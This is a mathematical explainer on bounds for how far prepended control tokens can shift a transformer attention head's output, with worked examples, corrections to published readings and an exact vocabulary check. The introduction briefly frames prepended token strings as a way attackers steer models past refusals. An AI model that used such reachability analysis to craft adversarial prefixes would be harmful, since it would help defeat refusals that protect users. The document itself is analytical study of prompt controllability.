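# Bounds on how far prepended tokens can shift a transformer's self-attention output

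## Attention layers, prepended tokens and the reachable set

A transformer is the type of neural network used in almost every large language model. It takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a self-attention component that mixes the vectors, so the output at one token depends on other tokens in the sequence. If someone puts k tokens of their choice in front of a fixed text, the layer's output at the text will change. The question is how much it can change, and whether we can calculate a limit from the layer's weights without testing any prompts.

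People often steer models by prepending tokens. A developer may place a system prompt ahead of a user's message, or an attacker may place a string of odd tokens ahead of a request that the model would otherwise refuse. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Witkowski et al., 2023) describes prompting as the cheapest, least invasive and least understood way to control a trained model. The paper proves a limit on how far prepended tokens can shift the output of a single attention layer.

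Aman Bhargava and Matt Thomson at Caltech and Cameron Witkowski and Manav Shah at the University of Toronto posted the first version of the paper in October 2023. Its bound assumed that no token vector is longer than 1. The paper has been heavily revised since, so it matters which version a citation refers to. In a January 2024 version, Bhargava and colleagues restated the theorem in terms of the reachable set (defined below). Bhargava and Looi (2024) presented that formulation in *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, a Caltech seminar in April. Shi-Zhuo Looi, a mathematician at Caltech, is an author of the current version, dated July 2024. Under that version's Self-Attention Control Theorem, a target output is unreachable if the part of the layer's original output at right angles to it exceeds a threshold that depends on the largest singular values of the weight matrices. Control theory and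 language models have been converging faster since 2023, according to *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026).

### One attention head in numbers

Call the k added vectors the control tokens and the m vectors of the fixed text the imposed tokens. An attention head has three weight matrices, W_q, W_key and W_v. Multiplying a token vector x by each of them gives that token's query, key and value. To find the output at token i, the head computes a score for every token j, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

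score: s_ij = (x_i W_q) · (x_j W_key) / √d_key

weight: a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il)

output: y_i = Σ_j a_ij (x_j W_v)

The dot in the first line is the dot product (multiply matching coordinates, then add), and d_key is the number of coordinates in a key. The second line is the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores, so a token whose score is one unit higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. Real layers run many heads side by side, each with its own matrices. The theorem concerns one head, and "layer" below means a layer with a single head.

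This example uses an invented head small enough to work out by hand. Token vectors have two coordinates and keys have one, so √d_key is 1. A vector's query is its second coordinate, and its key is minus its first coordinate. W_v has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The fixed text is x1 = (1, 0) and x2 = (0, 1), and we want the output at x2, whose query is 1. The control token is u = (−1, 0).

| Token | Score from x2 | Value | Weight without u | Weight with u |
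|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = (−1, 0) | 1 | (−2, −1) | – | 0.67 |
| x1 = (1, 0) | −1 | (2, 1) | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| x2 = (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 2) | 0.73 | 0.24 |

The unsteered output at x2, without the control token, is y0 = 0.27 × (2, 1) + 0.73 × (1, 2), or about (1.27, 1.73). Prepending the control token moves the output to about (−0.91, −0.09), reversing the sign of both coordinates.

In the last column, the control token takes 0.67 of the attention, a fraction called the control share from here on. The two imposed tokens split the rest in the same proportion as before, because adding u changes only the denominator of their weights. So the steered output is a third of y0 plus two thirds of the control token's value. In any head, a prefix shrinks the unsteered output towards zero and adds its own contribution. It can never remove y0 entirely, because exponentials are always positive and so the imposed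 tokens always keep some weight.

### Lengths and the largest singular value

The length (or norm) of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so (3, 4) has length 5. Let M_u be the greatest length a control token may have and M_x the length of the longest imposed token. The cap on control tokens is needed because doubling a control token u doubles its value vector, so a controller free to use vectors of any length could push the output arbitrarily far.

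In a real model, the vectors entering the first layer come from a finite table with one row per token, so M_u can be the length of the longest row. The theorem allows the controller to use any vector of length up to M_u, whether or not it represents a token. Since the token vectors are included, any output the controller can't reach under the theorem is also unreachable with real tokens.

To get from the length of a token to the length of its value, one needs to know how much W_v can stretch a vector. That depends on the vector's direction. Take the W_v of the example and feed it three vectors of length 1:

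- (1, 0) becomes (2, 1), with length about 2.24.
- (0.71, 0.71) becomes (2.12, 2.12), with length 3.
- (0.71, −0.71) comes out unchanged, with length 1.

The largest singular value of a matrix, written σ, is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. For this matrix, σ is 3. The matrix's other singular value, 1, is the factor for the direction it stretches least, but the theorem uses only σ.

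No permitted control token can have a value longer than σ_v M_u, where σ_v is the largest singular value of W_v. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so no control token can score higher than σ_q σ_key M_u M_x / √d_key. In the example, all the factors equal 1, so the maximum score is 1, and the control token u reaches it. In a trained model, a control token could reach the maximum only if the query and the best available key lined up perfectly.

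### What "reachable" means

Control theory is the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and power grids. A system has a state, an input that someone can choose, and a rule that determines the next state from both. A state is reachable from a starting point if some permitted input brings the system there in finite time, and the reachable set contains all such states. A heater can warm a cold room to 25 degrees but can't cool it below the outside temperature, so those lower temperatures are not in the reachable set. A system is controllable when the reachable set includes every possible state.

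Bhargava and colleagues first apply these definitions to text. The state is the token sequence so far. At each step either the controller writes a token or the model generates one, so the state keeps growing, unlike the fixed-size state of an aircraft. A text y is reachable from a starting text if some sequence of control tokens leads the model to produce y. They exclude the trivial solution in which the controller types y itself, and they remove chance by having the model always choose its most probable next token. They consider it mostly a design decision whether the control tokens come before or after the fixed text, and they concentrate on tokens placed before it, partly because system prompts are important.

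The reachable set can also be defined for a single attention layer. The layer acts once, so the definition doesn't involve time. The input matrix splits into a block U, whose rows are the k control tokens, and a block X0, whose rows are the m imposed tokens. The output splits the same way, and Y is the block at the imposed tokens. The reachable set contains every real matrix Y that the layer can produce from X0 with some U whose rows have norm at most M_u. A target Y* belongs to the set only if some such U gives Y = Y* exactly.

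Exact equality is a strict requirement, as counting the free numbers shows. The controller chooses k vectors, while the target prescribes m of them. If inputs and outputs have the same number of coordinates and k is smaller than m, the controller has fewer numbers to choose than the target fixes. The reachable outputs then have zero volume in the output space, like a curve in a room, so a target picked at random is almost certainly unreachable. This follows without any theorem about singular values. The theorem is more interesting for a single imposed token, or where it excludes a whole region of targets that counting does not rule out.

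Failing to reach an exact target vector need not matter to someone using the model, because a language model finally chooses one token from a finite list, and many slightly different vectors lead to the same choice. In the first version of their paper, Bhargava and colleagues said that controlling internal representations was far deeper than eliciting a particular token, and likely intractable with current technology. They framed the problem in terms of internal representations because that was productive for a proof.

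### Proofs that exclude, prompts that reach

There are two ways to bound a reachable set without computing it. A proof that the set lies inside some larger set gives an upper bound, because every output outside the larger set is unreachable. Finding control tokens that produce particular outputs gives a lower bound, which consists of those outputs.

For the invented head, we can show that one target is unreachable and another is reachable. Suppose that no control token may be longer than 1. Every output is a weighted average of values, and no value is longer than 3. An average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, so the target (10, 0) is unreachable however many control tokens are used. The point (−0.91, −0.09) is reachable, since u = (−1, 0) reaches it.

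The target (0, −2.5) has length 2.5, so the upper bound of 3 doesn't exclude it, but no prefix of any length can produce it. W_v stretches by 3 along one diagonal and only by 1 along the other, so the values of all permitted tokens fill a narrow ellipse. Attention averages these values, so its output stays in the ellipse, and (0, −2.5) lies well outside it. The bound is correct, but it allows the largest stretch in every direction. Any bound that uses only largest singular values can be loose in this way, so satisfying it doesn't show that a target can be reached.

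Lower bounds have the opposite weakness. Finding a prompt that works proves that an output is reachable, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is unreachable unless the search was exhaustive, which is infeasible for all but very short prompts. Bhargava and colleagues give the vocabulary of the Falcon models, one of the families they tested, as 65,536 tokens, which allows about 1.5 × 10^48 different ten-token prompts.

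The paper presents both upper and lower bounds, in the hope that the two approaches will help unify the understanding of these systems. The bounds apply to different things, so they don't bracket a single set. The upper bound concerns the output vectors of one attention head. The lower bound comes from prompt searches on complete models, in which prompts of ten tokens or fewer elicited the correct next token for over 97% of the Wikipedia passages tested. Bracketing a single set would require either extending the upper bound from the head through the rest of the model or running the searches on the head alone.

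### The rest of the transformer

In a complete model, each token enters as a row of a table, usually with information about its position, and passes through dozens of layers of the same design. Each layer first applies several attention heads. In a language model, a causal mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero, so the output at a token depends only on that token and those before it. Control tokens come first, so the mask never hides them from the text. It only removes some imposed tokens from the sums in the formula, and at the last token of the text it removes none. The layer then adds the attention output to the incoming vector through a residual connection. A feed-forward block, a small neural network with a non-linear step in the middle, processes each token's vector separately, and a second residual connection adds its result. Normalisation steps, usually placed before the attention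 and before the feed-forward block, rescale each vector to a standard size. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into one score for each entry in its vocabulary, and under the deterministic rule described above it outputs the token with the highest score. Only attention moves information between tokens, so any effect a prefix has on the text must pass through the attention heads, which is the reason for studying the limits of a single head. However, the vectors of the imposed tokens, X0, are fixed only in the first layer, because from the second layer on they already depend on the prefix.

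## What the theorem rules out: directions, not distances

The Self-Attention Control Theorem tests one imposed token at a time. It excludes a target when the misaligned part of the unsteered output y0, meaning the part at right angles to the target, is longer than a threshold, because no permitted control tokens could then contribute enough to cancel it. The threshold is

kγ = k × (e^α / g) × σ_v M_u

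The exponent α = σ_q σ_key M_u M_x / √d_key, or score ceiling, is the highest score a control token can get. The number g is the sum of the imposed tokens' exponentiated scores, which is the softmax denominator with no prepended tokens.

For the two-token text worked out earlier, the theorem excludes nothing. With one control token, the threshold is about 6, but y0 has length 2.1, so no component of y0 can reach it. The theorem could exclude something only if the text received a larger share of the attention.

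If that head keeps its queries and keys but W_v is the identity matrix, every token is its own value. The text now has 20 tokens, 15 copies of (0, 1) and 5 of (0, −1). All their keys are zero, so every score is 0, every weight is 1/20 and g is 20. The unsteered output at any (0, 1) token is (0, 0.5). If control tokens can have length at most 1, α and σ_v M_u both equal 1, and each control token adds e/20, or about 0.136, to the threshold.

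### The test as an angle

Let θ be the angle between the target and y0. The part of y0 at right angles to the target has length ‖y0‖ sin θ, so the theorem excludes the target when

‖y0‖ sin θ > kγ

With one control token, the theorem excludes every target at an angle between 16° and 164° from y0 (a sine above 0.27). With two, it allows turns of up to about 33°, and with three, up to about 55°. With four, the threshold (0.54) is larger than the length of y0 (0.5), so the theorem excludes no targets.

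The switch is more abrupt for a real head, whose output has many more than two coordinates. In a high-dimensional space, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to y0, so the sine of its angle to y0 is close to 1. The theorem therefore excludes almost all directions until kγ gets close to ‖y0‖, and none once kγ exceeds ‖y0‖.

The test does not use the target's length. Multiplying a target by ten leaves θ unchanged, and reversing it changes θ to 180° − θ, which has the same sine. The sine is therefore zero both for a target exactly opposite to y0 and for one in the same direction as y0 but ten times as long. The theorem excludes neither, even for a single control token, although the first would require reversing the output and the second would require an output of length 5 from a head whose values are never longer than 1.

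The theorem limits how far a prefix can rotate the output, but we need a different bound on how far a prefix can move it.

### A bound on the distance

In the first worked example, the steered output was a mixture of the unsteered output and the control token's value. The same holds for every head and any number of control tokens. In *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, He, Ma and colleagues (2021) derived this formula for prefix tuning, which adapts a trained model by prepending trainable vectors to the keys and values in each layer. They wanted to relate the method to adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a frozen network. Prompt tuning prepends its trainable vectors to the input tokens, as in the theorem's setting, and *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) contains the corresponding derivation.

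Write p for the control share and c for the weighted average of the control tokens' values. Then:

steered output: y = (1 − p) y0 + p c

shift: y − y0 = p (c − y0)

The average c can't be longer than σ_v M_u, because no single value is. The distance between c and y0 is therefore at most σ_v M_u + ‖y0‖. As for the share, each control token's exponentiated score is at most e^α, so k of them add at most k e^α to a softmax denominator that already contains g. This gives the displacement bound:

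‖y − y0‖ ≤ p (σ_v M_u + ‖y0‖), with p ≤ k e^α / (g + k e^α)

Bhargava and colleagues don't state this bound, but everything in it comes from their proof. In the running example, σ_v M_u + ‖y0‖ is 1.5, which gives the following values.

| Control tokens | Largest possible share | Threshold kγ | Widest turn the theorem allows | Displacement bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 16° | 0.18 |
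| 2 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 33° | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 55° | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 1.36 | any | 0.86 |
| no limit | 1 | no limit | any | 1.5 |

The bound is reasonably close to the largest shift this head can produce. The best single control token, about (−0.94, −0.34), shifts the output by 0.14, against a bound of 0.18. The bound is larger because it assumes one token has both the highest score and the value farthest from y0, but the token with the highest score, (−1, 0), doesn't have the farthest value.

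The bound rules out both targets that the theorem misses, although it rules out the second only when there are few control tokens. The target ten times as long as y0 is 4.5 away, and no number of control tokens can shift the output by more than 1.5. The opposite target, (0, −0.5), is 1 away, so the bound excludes it for up to 14 control tokens. With 15 or more, the bound no longer excludes it, and enough tokens can reach it. For example, forty copies of (0, −1) receive two thirds of the attention and shift the output exactly to the target.

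### The shape of the region left open

A bound on the distance from y0 doesn't show which directions the output can move in. The mixing formula puts every steered output on a line segment between y0 and some point within σ_v M_u of zero. Together, these segments fill the convex hull of y0 and the ball of radius σ_v M_u around zero, which is the smallest region without dents that contains both. The reachable set lies inside this hull for any number of control tokens.

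For a given k, the share has a maximum, so the output can move only part of the way along each line. This shrinks the ball by a factor equal to the maximum share and moves its centre towards y0. In the example, y0 lies within the ball, so the hull is just the shrunken ball, which is a disc in two dimensions. With one control token, the outputs that the theorem does not rule out form a disc of radius 0.12 centred at (0, 0.44). With ten, the radius is 0.58 and the centre is (0, 0.21).

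In the same picture, the theorem's angle is the 16° between y0 and either of the two lines from zero that just touch the one-token disc. The theorem leaves open everything between those lines, at any length, plus the mirror image on the far side of zero, while the mixing formula leaves open only the disc. In any head, the mixing formula also excludes every target that the theorem excludes for the same number of control tokens. The angle test therefore rules out nothing more for someone who has computed g, α and σ_v M_u.

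The point of the one-token disc farthest from y0 is (0, 0.32), which lies on the line from y0 to the origin. It has the same direction as y0, so the sine of the angle between them is zero. The largest shift the displacement bound permits therefore involves no rotation.

With four or more control tokens, the disc contains zero, so the theorem no longer rules out any direction. The disc still excludes every point outside it.

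The first version of the paper had a condition that did take account of length. With token lengths capped at 1, Bhargava and colleagues proved a target y* unreachable if

‖y* + (g / (k e^α)) (y* − y0)‖ > σ_v

The vector between the bars is the average value that the control tokens would need to produce y* while taking the largest share available to them. Rearranging the inequality shows that it excludes exactly the targets outside the shrunken ball. For the opposite target and one control token, the required average would have length 7.9, but the longest available value has length 1. The older condition is more informative about distance than the current version's simpler test, which no longer depends on the target's length.

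This applies to each imposed token separately, with its own y0 and g, but the shifts at different tokens are not independent. He et al. point out that a prefix always adds a combination of the same few vectors, one per prefix position. A controller with three control tokens mixes the same three value vectors at all twenty positions, so the hulls allow many combinations of outputs that no single prefix can produce.

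### Why one bound grows and the other levels off

Going from one control token to ten, or from ten to a hundred, multiplies the theorem's threshold by ten. The displacement bound grows by a factor of 4.8 in the first step, reaching 0.86, but rises only to 1.40 in the second.

To align the output with a target, the control tokens have to cancel the misaligned part of what remains of y0. This depends on the ratio of attention on the control tokens to attention on the imposed tokens, p / (1 − p). The ratio is at most k e^α / g, which grows in proportion to k without limit. The distance bound depends instead on p itself, the control tokens' share of the attention, which can't exceed 1.

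For small k the two quantities are nearly equal, and both bounds grow almost linearly. They differ noticeably once k approaches g / e^α, the number of control tokens at which the largest possible share reaches one half, which is between seven and eight in the example. Because g is a sum over the imposed tokens, a text twice as long with similar scores needs twice as many control tokens for the same share. But if α is large, even one control token may have a maximum share close to 1, and the displacement bound then starts near its limit.

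That limit doesn't depend on the queries or keys. Since y0 is an average of the imposed tokens' values, it can't be longer than σ_v M_x. So no prefix, however many tokens it has, can shift a head's output by more than σ_v (M_u + M_x). This bound is loose (it gives 2 in the example, where the actual limit is 1.5), but computing it requires only one singular value and two token lengths.

The levelling off occurs because the softmax weights must add up to 1. An adapter's output is added at full strength, with no matching reduction in the original output. He et al. describe this as the difference between weighted and unweighted addition. No attention share limits an adapter's effect, so a bound on it would have to come from the size of the adapter's output.

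### Three readings to correct

Two remarks in the current version's appendix don't match its formulas. Bhargava and colleagues write β for the upper limit on the length of the control tokens' contribution, p c, and say that β saturates to 1 as k or α grows. In their formula, β is the maximum share multiplied by σ_v M_u. The share tends to 1, so for a fixed M_u, β tends to σ_v M_u.

The slip makes no difference in the running example, where σ_v M_u is 1, but it matters in the two-token head, where σ_v is 3. There a single control token received two thirds of the attention and had a value of length 2.24, so its contribution had length about 1.5. Anyone who took 1 as the maximum would wrongly conclude that no prefix could reach that output. The theorem is unaffected because its proof uses the formula, not the remark.

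A larger g lowers the threshold and so excludes more targets, because a target is unreachable when the misaligned part of y0 exceeds the threshold. Bhargava and colleagues correctly note that the threshold falls, but they mistakenly add that this may make a target easier to reach and so enlarge the reachable set. Doubling the example text to thirty copies of (0, 1) and ten of (0, −1) leaves y0 unchanged and raises g to 40. One control token can then turn the output by at most 8° instead of 16°, and the displacement bound falls from 0.18 to 0.10. This happens because the imposed tokens hold more of the attention when g is large, which leaves less for the control tokens. The 2023 version correctly gave a large g with very few control tokens as the typical case in which steering fails.

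As k grows, the theorem's upper bound loosens and the set of targets it proves unreachable shrinks, but this doesn't show that any new target has become reachable. A target that the theorem no longer rules out may still be unreachable for some other reason. Overlooking this is the third misreading of the theorem, and the easiest to make. In their 2026 survey, Nosrati and colleagues restate the theorem, observe that the threshold grows linearly with k, and conclude that longer control inputs expand the effective reach of self-attention layers. Bhargava and colleagues come close to the same mistake when they remark that the set of unreachable targets becomes smaller as k grows.

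The theorem can fail to exclude directions that the output can't reach. We can see this by replacing W_v in the example with a matrix that keeps a token's second coordinate and sets the first to zero. Its largest singular value is still 1, and y0, g and α stay the same, so the thresholds do too. With four or more control tokens, the theorem excludes no direction. But all the values now lie on the vertical axis, and so does every average of them, so no number of control tokens can move the output off that axis.

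The survey's conclusion may well be true of most heads. It is true of the original example, where one copy of (0, −1) shifts the output by 0.07 and forty copies shift it by 1. But the evidence for that is the control tokens and their outputs, not the linear growth of kγ.

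## How loose the singular-value threshold is

If a prefix has at least as many tokens as the text after it, the theorem rules out no output. This holds for every head and every text, provided that control tokens may have norms as large as the largest imposed token's (M_u ≥ M_x). Bhargava and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows quickly from their definitions.

The score between two imposed tokens is at most σ_q σ_key M_x² / √d_key, which is no more than the score ceiling α when M_u ≥ M_x. Each of the m terms in g is therefore at most e^α, so g is at most m e^α. Putting this into the threshold gives

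kγ = k × (e^α / g) × σ_v M_u ≥ (k/m) × σ_v M_u

The length of the unsteered output y0 is at most σ_v M_x, and hence at most σ_v M_u. When k is at least m, the threshold is at least the length of y0, so no part of y0 can exceed it.

The condition on lengths is mild because normalisation makes the vectors about equally long. Under a causal mask, the token at position i of the text attends to only i imposed tokens, so i replaces m. With ten control tokens, the theorem cannot rule anything out at the first ten positions of a text, however long the text is.

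No stronger result holds for all heads. Suppose a head's three weight matrices are all the identity, the text is m copies of one token x, and control tokens can have the same length as x. Then every imposed score equals α, y0 equals x, and the threshold is exactly k/m times the length of y0. The theorem excludes every target perpendicular to x when k is less than m.

Most texts are much less favourable to the theorem. To exclude anything, g must be larger than k e^α, and g is at most m times the exponential of the largest imposed score. So the theorem can exclude a target only if

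largest imposed score > α − ln(m/k)

With one control token and a text of a million tokens, ln(m/k) is about 14, so some imposed token must score within 14 of the ceiling.

### The exponential at realistic size

Many models with seven or eight billion parameters use vectors of 4,096 coordinates and heads of 128. Normalisation gives each vector a length of about √4096, or 64. If the largest singular values of W_q and W_key are 1, then

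α = 64 × 64 / √128 ≈ 362, and e^α ≈ 10^157

If all the imposed scores were zero, the text would need more than 10^157 tokens before the theorem could exclude a target for a single control token.

Small differences in score can make attention very uneven. A lemma in *Learning Less Is More* (2026) gives the minimum gap between the highest and lowest scores for one token to take a given share of the attention. For a 99% share against 1,000 other tokens, the gap must be at least 11.5, and 11.5 is enough when the other scores are equal.

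### Measured weights and scores

The assumption that the singular values are 1 favors the theorem for some models. In *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training*, Emadi (2026) measured query–key weights to predict the largest possible attention score from the weights alone. A common 8-bit number format can't represent values above 448, and a larger score can corrupt a training run.

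Emadi uses the largest singular value of the product W_q W_keyᵀ. This value is at most σ_q σ_key, and it is smaller unless the most-stretched outputs of W_q and W_key point in the same direction. The resulting ceiling is therefore at least as tight as the theorem's α.

Each published value is the largest singular value of the sum of the products for all the heads in a layer. The largest singular value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest singular values, so at least one head's largest singular value must be no smaller than the published value divided by the number of heads. The last column of the table gives the score ceiling that corresponds to this minimum, assuming each vector's length is the square root of the model's width.

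| Model | Largest singular value, mean over layers | Range over layers | At least one head in an average layer has a ceiling of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 83.1 | 55.8–483.9 | 665 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9 | 2.4–46.8 | 55 |
| Llama-2-13B | 198.4 | 134.4–463.5 | 2,200 |
| Llama-2-70B | 584.2 | 264.6–1,786.1 | 6,600 |

In three of the four models, the first layer has the largest value. This is a drawback for the theorem because the first layer is the only one where the imposed vectors don't depend on the prefix.

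Actual scores are far below the ceilings. Emadi found that the largest scores during the first 100 steps of a fine-tuning run on Llama-2-13B were between 0.007% and 0.047% of the layer-wide ceiling, which is below 100 even in the layer with the largest singular value. Every layer has at least one head with a ceiling of about 1,500 or more. The gap for that head is at least 1,400, while the theorem requires a gap of less than ln(m/k).

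These figures are approximate because models usually rescale each coordinate by a learned factor after normalising, which changes the vectors' lengths. If the rescaling halved every length, the ceilings would fall to a quarter of their values, but the gap would still be more than 250.

Other measurements show how much scores vary between models:

- *Photonic Exponential Approximation via Cascaded TFLN Microring Resonators toward Softmax* (2026) reports score ranges for texts of 128 tokens. Leaving out the tail of negligible weights, the 99th percentile of the range was at most about 9.7.
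- *Online Pseudo-average Shifting Attention(PASA) for Robust Low-precision LLM Inference* (2025) found raw query–key products from −226,360 to 27,757 in a Qwen2 model. Dividing by √128 gives scores from about −20,000 to 2,450.
- In Qwen2.5-7B, the average key length differed by a factor of 17 between layers, according to *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026). Scores are proportional to key length, so one value of α can't describe a whole model.

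The Qwen2 scores show that a ceiling in the thousands isn't absurd, but large scores make the theorem more useful only if they come close to the ceiling.

Some models use query–key normalisation, which rescales every query and key to a fixed length. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) explains that this controls the growth of scores. If the fixed length is √128 and there is no learned rescaling, no score can exceed 11.3. The exponential is then about 80,000 instead of 10^157, and the theorem could exclude targets for some very long texts.

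### Using the token's actual query

The ceiling α assumes that the imposed token's query is as long as the weights allow and that some control token's key lines up with it perfectly. The controller can choose the key, but the text determines the query. The largest score that any control token can get from imposed token i is therefore

A = M_u × ‖W_key W_qᵀ x_i‖ / √d_key

The bars denote length, and x_i is a column vector. A control token has exactly this score if its length is M_u and it points along the vector between the bars. The theorem uses α only to limit the control tokens' scores, so A can take its place, and the resulting threshold is never larger. Computing it takes only one matrix–vector calculation per imposed token.

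In the earlier head of width 4,096, W_q keeps only 128 of the 4,096 dimensions. If all 128 singular values of W_q and of W_key are 1, applying W_q to a token vector pointing in a random direction leaves √(128/4096), or 0.18, of its length. A is then 64, compared with 362 for α.

Unequal singular values lower A further. *SAKI-RoPE* (Zhang, 2026) measured the query–key products of single heads in open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found a median stable rank of 27.7 out of 128. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, so it would be 128 if all the singular values were equal. For a query from a random direction, a stable rank of 27.7 makes A about 8% of the ceiling, or about 30 if the ceiling is 362.

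Bhargava and colleagues say the bound is loose when a few singular values are very large and many are small. In a head with Zhang's median stable rank, this unevenness lowers A by a factor of about 2.1. The head also reads only 128 of 4,096 dimensions, which lowers A more, by a factor of 5.7, even if the singular values are equal.

*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) describes the spectrum of the query–key weights as flat, while Zhang calls it heavy-tailed. The descriptions rest on different measures, effective rank and stable rank. In three models with 128-dimensional heads, the first paper found that the weights had an effective rank of 66–75, so many directions matter. Stable rank is sensitive to how far the largest singular value exceeds the others.

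Token vectors in real text don't point in random directions, so A has to be calculated for the text in question. In models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions, A also has to be calculated for each distance between the control token and token i. The rotation comes between W_q and W_keyᵀ and preserves lengths, so the original α remains valid. Emadi has no proof that the ceiling based on the unrotated product remains valid too, but it held in every layer tested of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B.

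Replacing α with A doesn't remove the k ≥ m limit. No imposed token can score more than A either, because a control token could be identical to it. So g is at most m e^A, and the argument at the start of this section applies again.

### Winning attention and carrying the right value

Like the displacement bound, the theorem combines the highest score with the longest value, although both depend on the same vector u. A control token can cancel the misaligned part of y0 only if it has a high score and a value that points against that part.

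How loose the threshold is depends on the angle between the direction in token-vector space that raises the score fastest and the direction that adds most to the needed value. Suppose W_v is the identity, so it stretches every direction equally.

If the directions are perpendicular, the cost is small. A control token that points straight along the score direction gets score A but contributes nothing to the needed value. Tilting it by a small angle φ (in radians) lowers the score to about A − Aφ²/2 and gives it a fraction φ of the largest value. The product of the exponentiated score and the value is greatest when φ is 1/√A. The score has then fallen by only one half, and the product is smaller than the theorem assumes by a factor of about

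√(eA)

For A = 64, the best tilt is about 7° and the factor is 13. For A = 362, the factor is 31. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so this is probably the usual case. A factor of 13 or 31 hardly matters compared with 10^157.

If the directions are opposite, any control token with the needed value has a negative score. The product is largest when the value is 1/A of its maximum and the score is −1 (for A of at least 1). Even then, it is smaller than the theorem assumes by a factor of A e^(A+1), which grows exponentially with A.

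The twenty-token example from earlier shows the difference even though A is only 1. With four control tokens, the theorem excludes no direction, and the displacement argument allows the output to move 0.35 to the left or right. The control token (−1, 0) has score 1 and a value pointing left, so four copies move the output 0.35 to the left. Moving right requires tokens like (1, 0), whose score is −1, and four of them move the output only 0.07.

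### Equal singular values don't make the bound tight

Bhargava and colleagues say that the bound is tight if all the singular values are equal, as when W_q and W_key are orthogonal matrices, which preserve every length. If the matrices are square, this is true of the score ceiling for the longest imposed token, because that token's query has the greatest possible length and some control token reaches the ceiling. In a real head with 4,096 inputs and 128 outputs, W_q can't preserve every length, so the ceiling can be loose even when the singular values are equal.

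The threshold can be loose in a square head too. One example is the earlier head with three identity matrices, with a text of ten copies of x and the length of x chosen so that α is 5. For a target perpendicular to x, the theorem excludes prefixes of up to nine control tokens. But a control token gets a high score from x only if it points in roughly the same direction as x, and its value then reinforces y0 instead of cancelling it. This is the case of opposite directions, so the controller needs 10 × 5e^6 tokens, or about 20,000.

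Changing W_key from the identity to minus the identity leaves all the singular values equal to 1. The highest-scoring token is then −x, and its value is exactly opposite to y0. The theorem excludes a perpendicular target only while k e^10 is less than m. Once k e^10 reaches m, k copies of −x can cancel y0, so the threshold is tight. The bound is therefore exact for this head but loose by a factor of 2,000 for the previous one, even though both have the same singular values. Tightness depends on how the value matrix lines up with the query–key matrices, which can't be determined from the singular values.

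### Real tokens instead of a ball of vectors

The theorem assumes that the controller can use any vector up to length M_u. This is nearly true in prompt tuning, but someone typing a prompt can use only the vectors in the vocabulary table.

The difference is large in 4,096 dimensions because a table of tokens covers very few of the possible directions. Suppose again that all the singular values are 1, and that a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens has vectors of length 64 in random directions. Each token's score from x_i is then roughly a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The highest of the 65,536 scores is typically about 4.3, compared with 64 for a free vector.

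| What the control token may be | Largest score | Exponential of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Any vector, with the best possible query (the theorem) | 362 | 10^157 |
| Any vector, with a query from a random direction | 64 | 6 × 10^27 |
| The best of 65,536 random tokens | 4.3 | about 70 |

With a text of 1,000 random tokens, g is about 1,650. One copy of the best token would take about 4% of the attention, and ten copies about 31%. A free vector with a score of 64 would take nearly all of it. So the displacement bound could be informative for a real vocabulary, even though it is useless with the theorem's own α.

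Trained tokens should produce longer keys than random ones, since training shapes the token table and the heads together. In the first layer of Mistral-7B, Emadi found that the part of the token vectors that W_key can read had 3.74 times the squared length expected for random directions, which makes the keys nearly twice as long. In the last layer the ratio of squared lengths was 1.40.

Measurements on text suggest that real tokens use only a small part of what the ball allows. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) compared key lengths within texts from Project Gutenberg. In the LLaMA family, the largest squared key length was on average about 1.5 times the mean, so the longest key was only about 1.2 times as long as a typical one. By comparison, the ball contains vectors that lie entirely within the 128 dimensions the head reads, and with equal singular values their keys are 5.7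 times as long as those of random vectors. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* found that in the models whose weights had an effective rank of 66–75, the scores produced on text had an effective rank of only 10–11.

Neither measurement covers rare tokens or odd strings, which a controller is free to use. The safe course is to check the whole vocabulary.

### An exact check for one direction

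In the first layer, it is possible to calculate exactly how far a prefix of real tokens can push the output in one chosen direction. Let n be a vector of length 1 in that direction. For each vocabulary token w, calculate its score s_w from the imposed token and its value v_w. With k copies of w in front of the text, the output's component along n is

t_w = (g (n · y0) + k e^(s_w) (n · v_w)) / (g + k e^(s_w))

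Let t be the largest t_w in the vocabulary. No prefix of k tokens, mixed or not, gives a larger component than t. To see why, rearrange t_w ≤ t into

k e^(s_w) (n · v_w − t) ≤ g (t − n · y0)

This holds for every token in the vocabulary, so it holds for each of the k tokens in any prefix. Adding these k inequalities and dividing by k gives the same limit for the whole prefix. Rearranging that limit shows that the prefix's component along n is at most t. The best prefix for a single direction is therefore one token repeated k times. Shorter prefixes can't do better than the larger of t and n · y0.

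The calculation takes 65,536 evaluations for Falcon's vocabulary, however long the prefix. A target is unreachable if its component along n exceeds both t and n · y0.

This check uses each token's actual score and value together, so it avoids all the sources of looseness described above. It also avoids the k ≥ m limit, which arises when a test treats scores and values separately. For example, if neither y0 nor any token's value has a positive component along n, then no prefix of any length can produce an output that has one. The theorem did not detect this in the earlier example where every value lay on the vertical axis.

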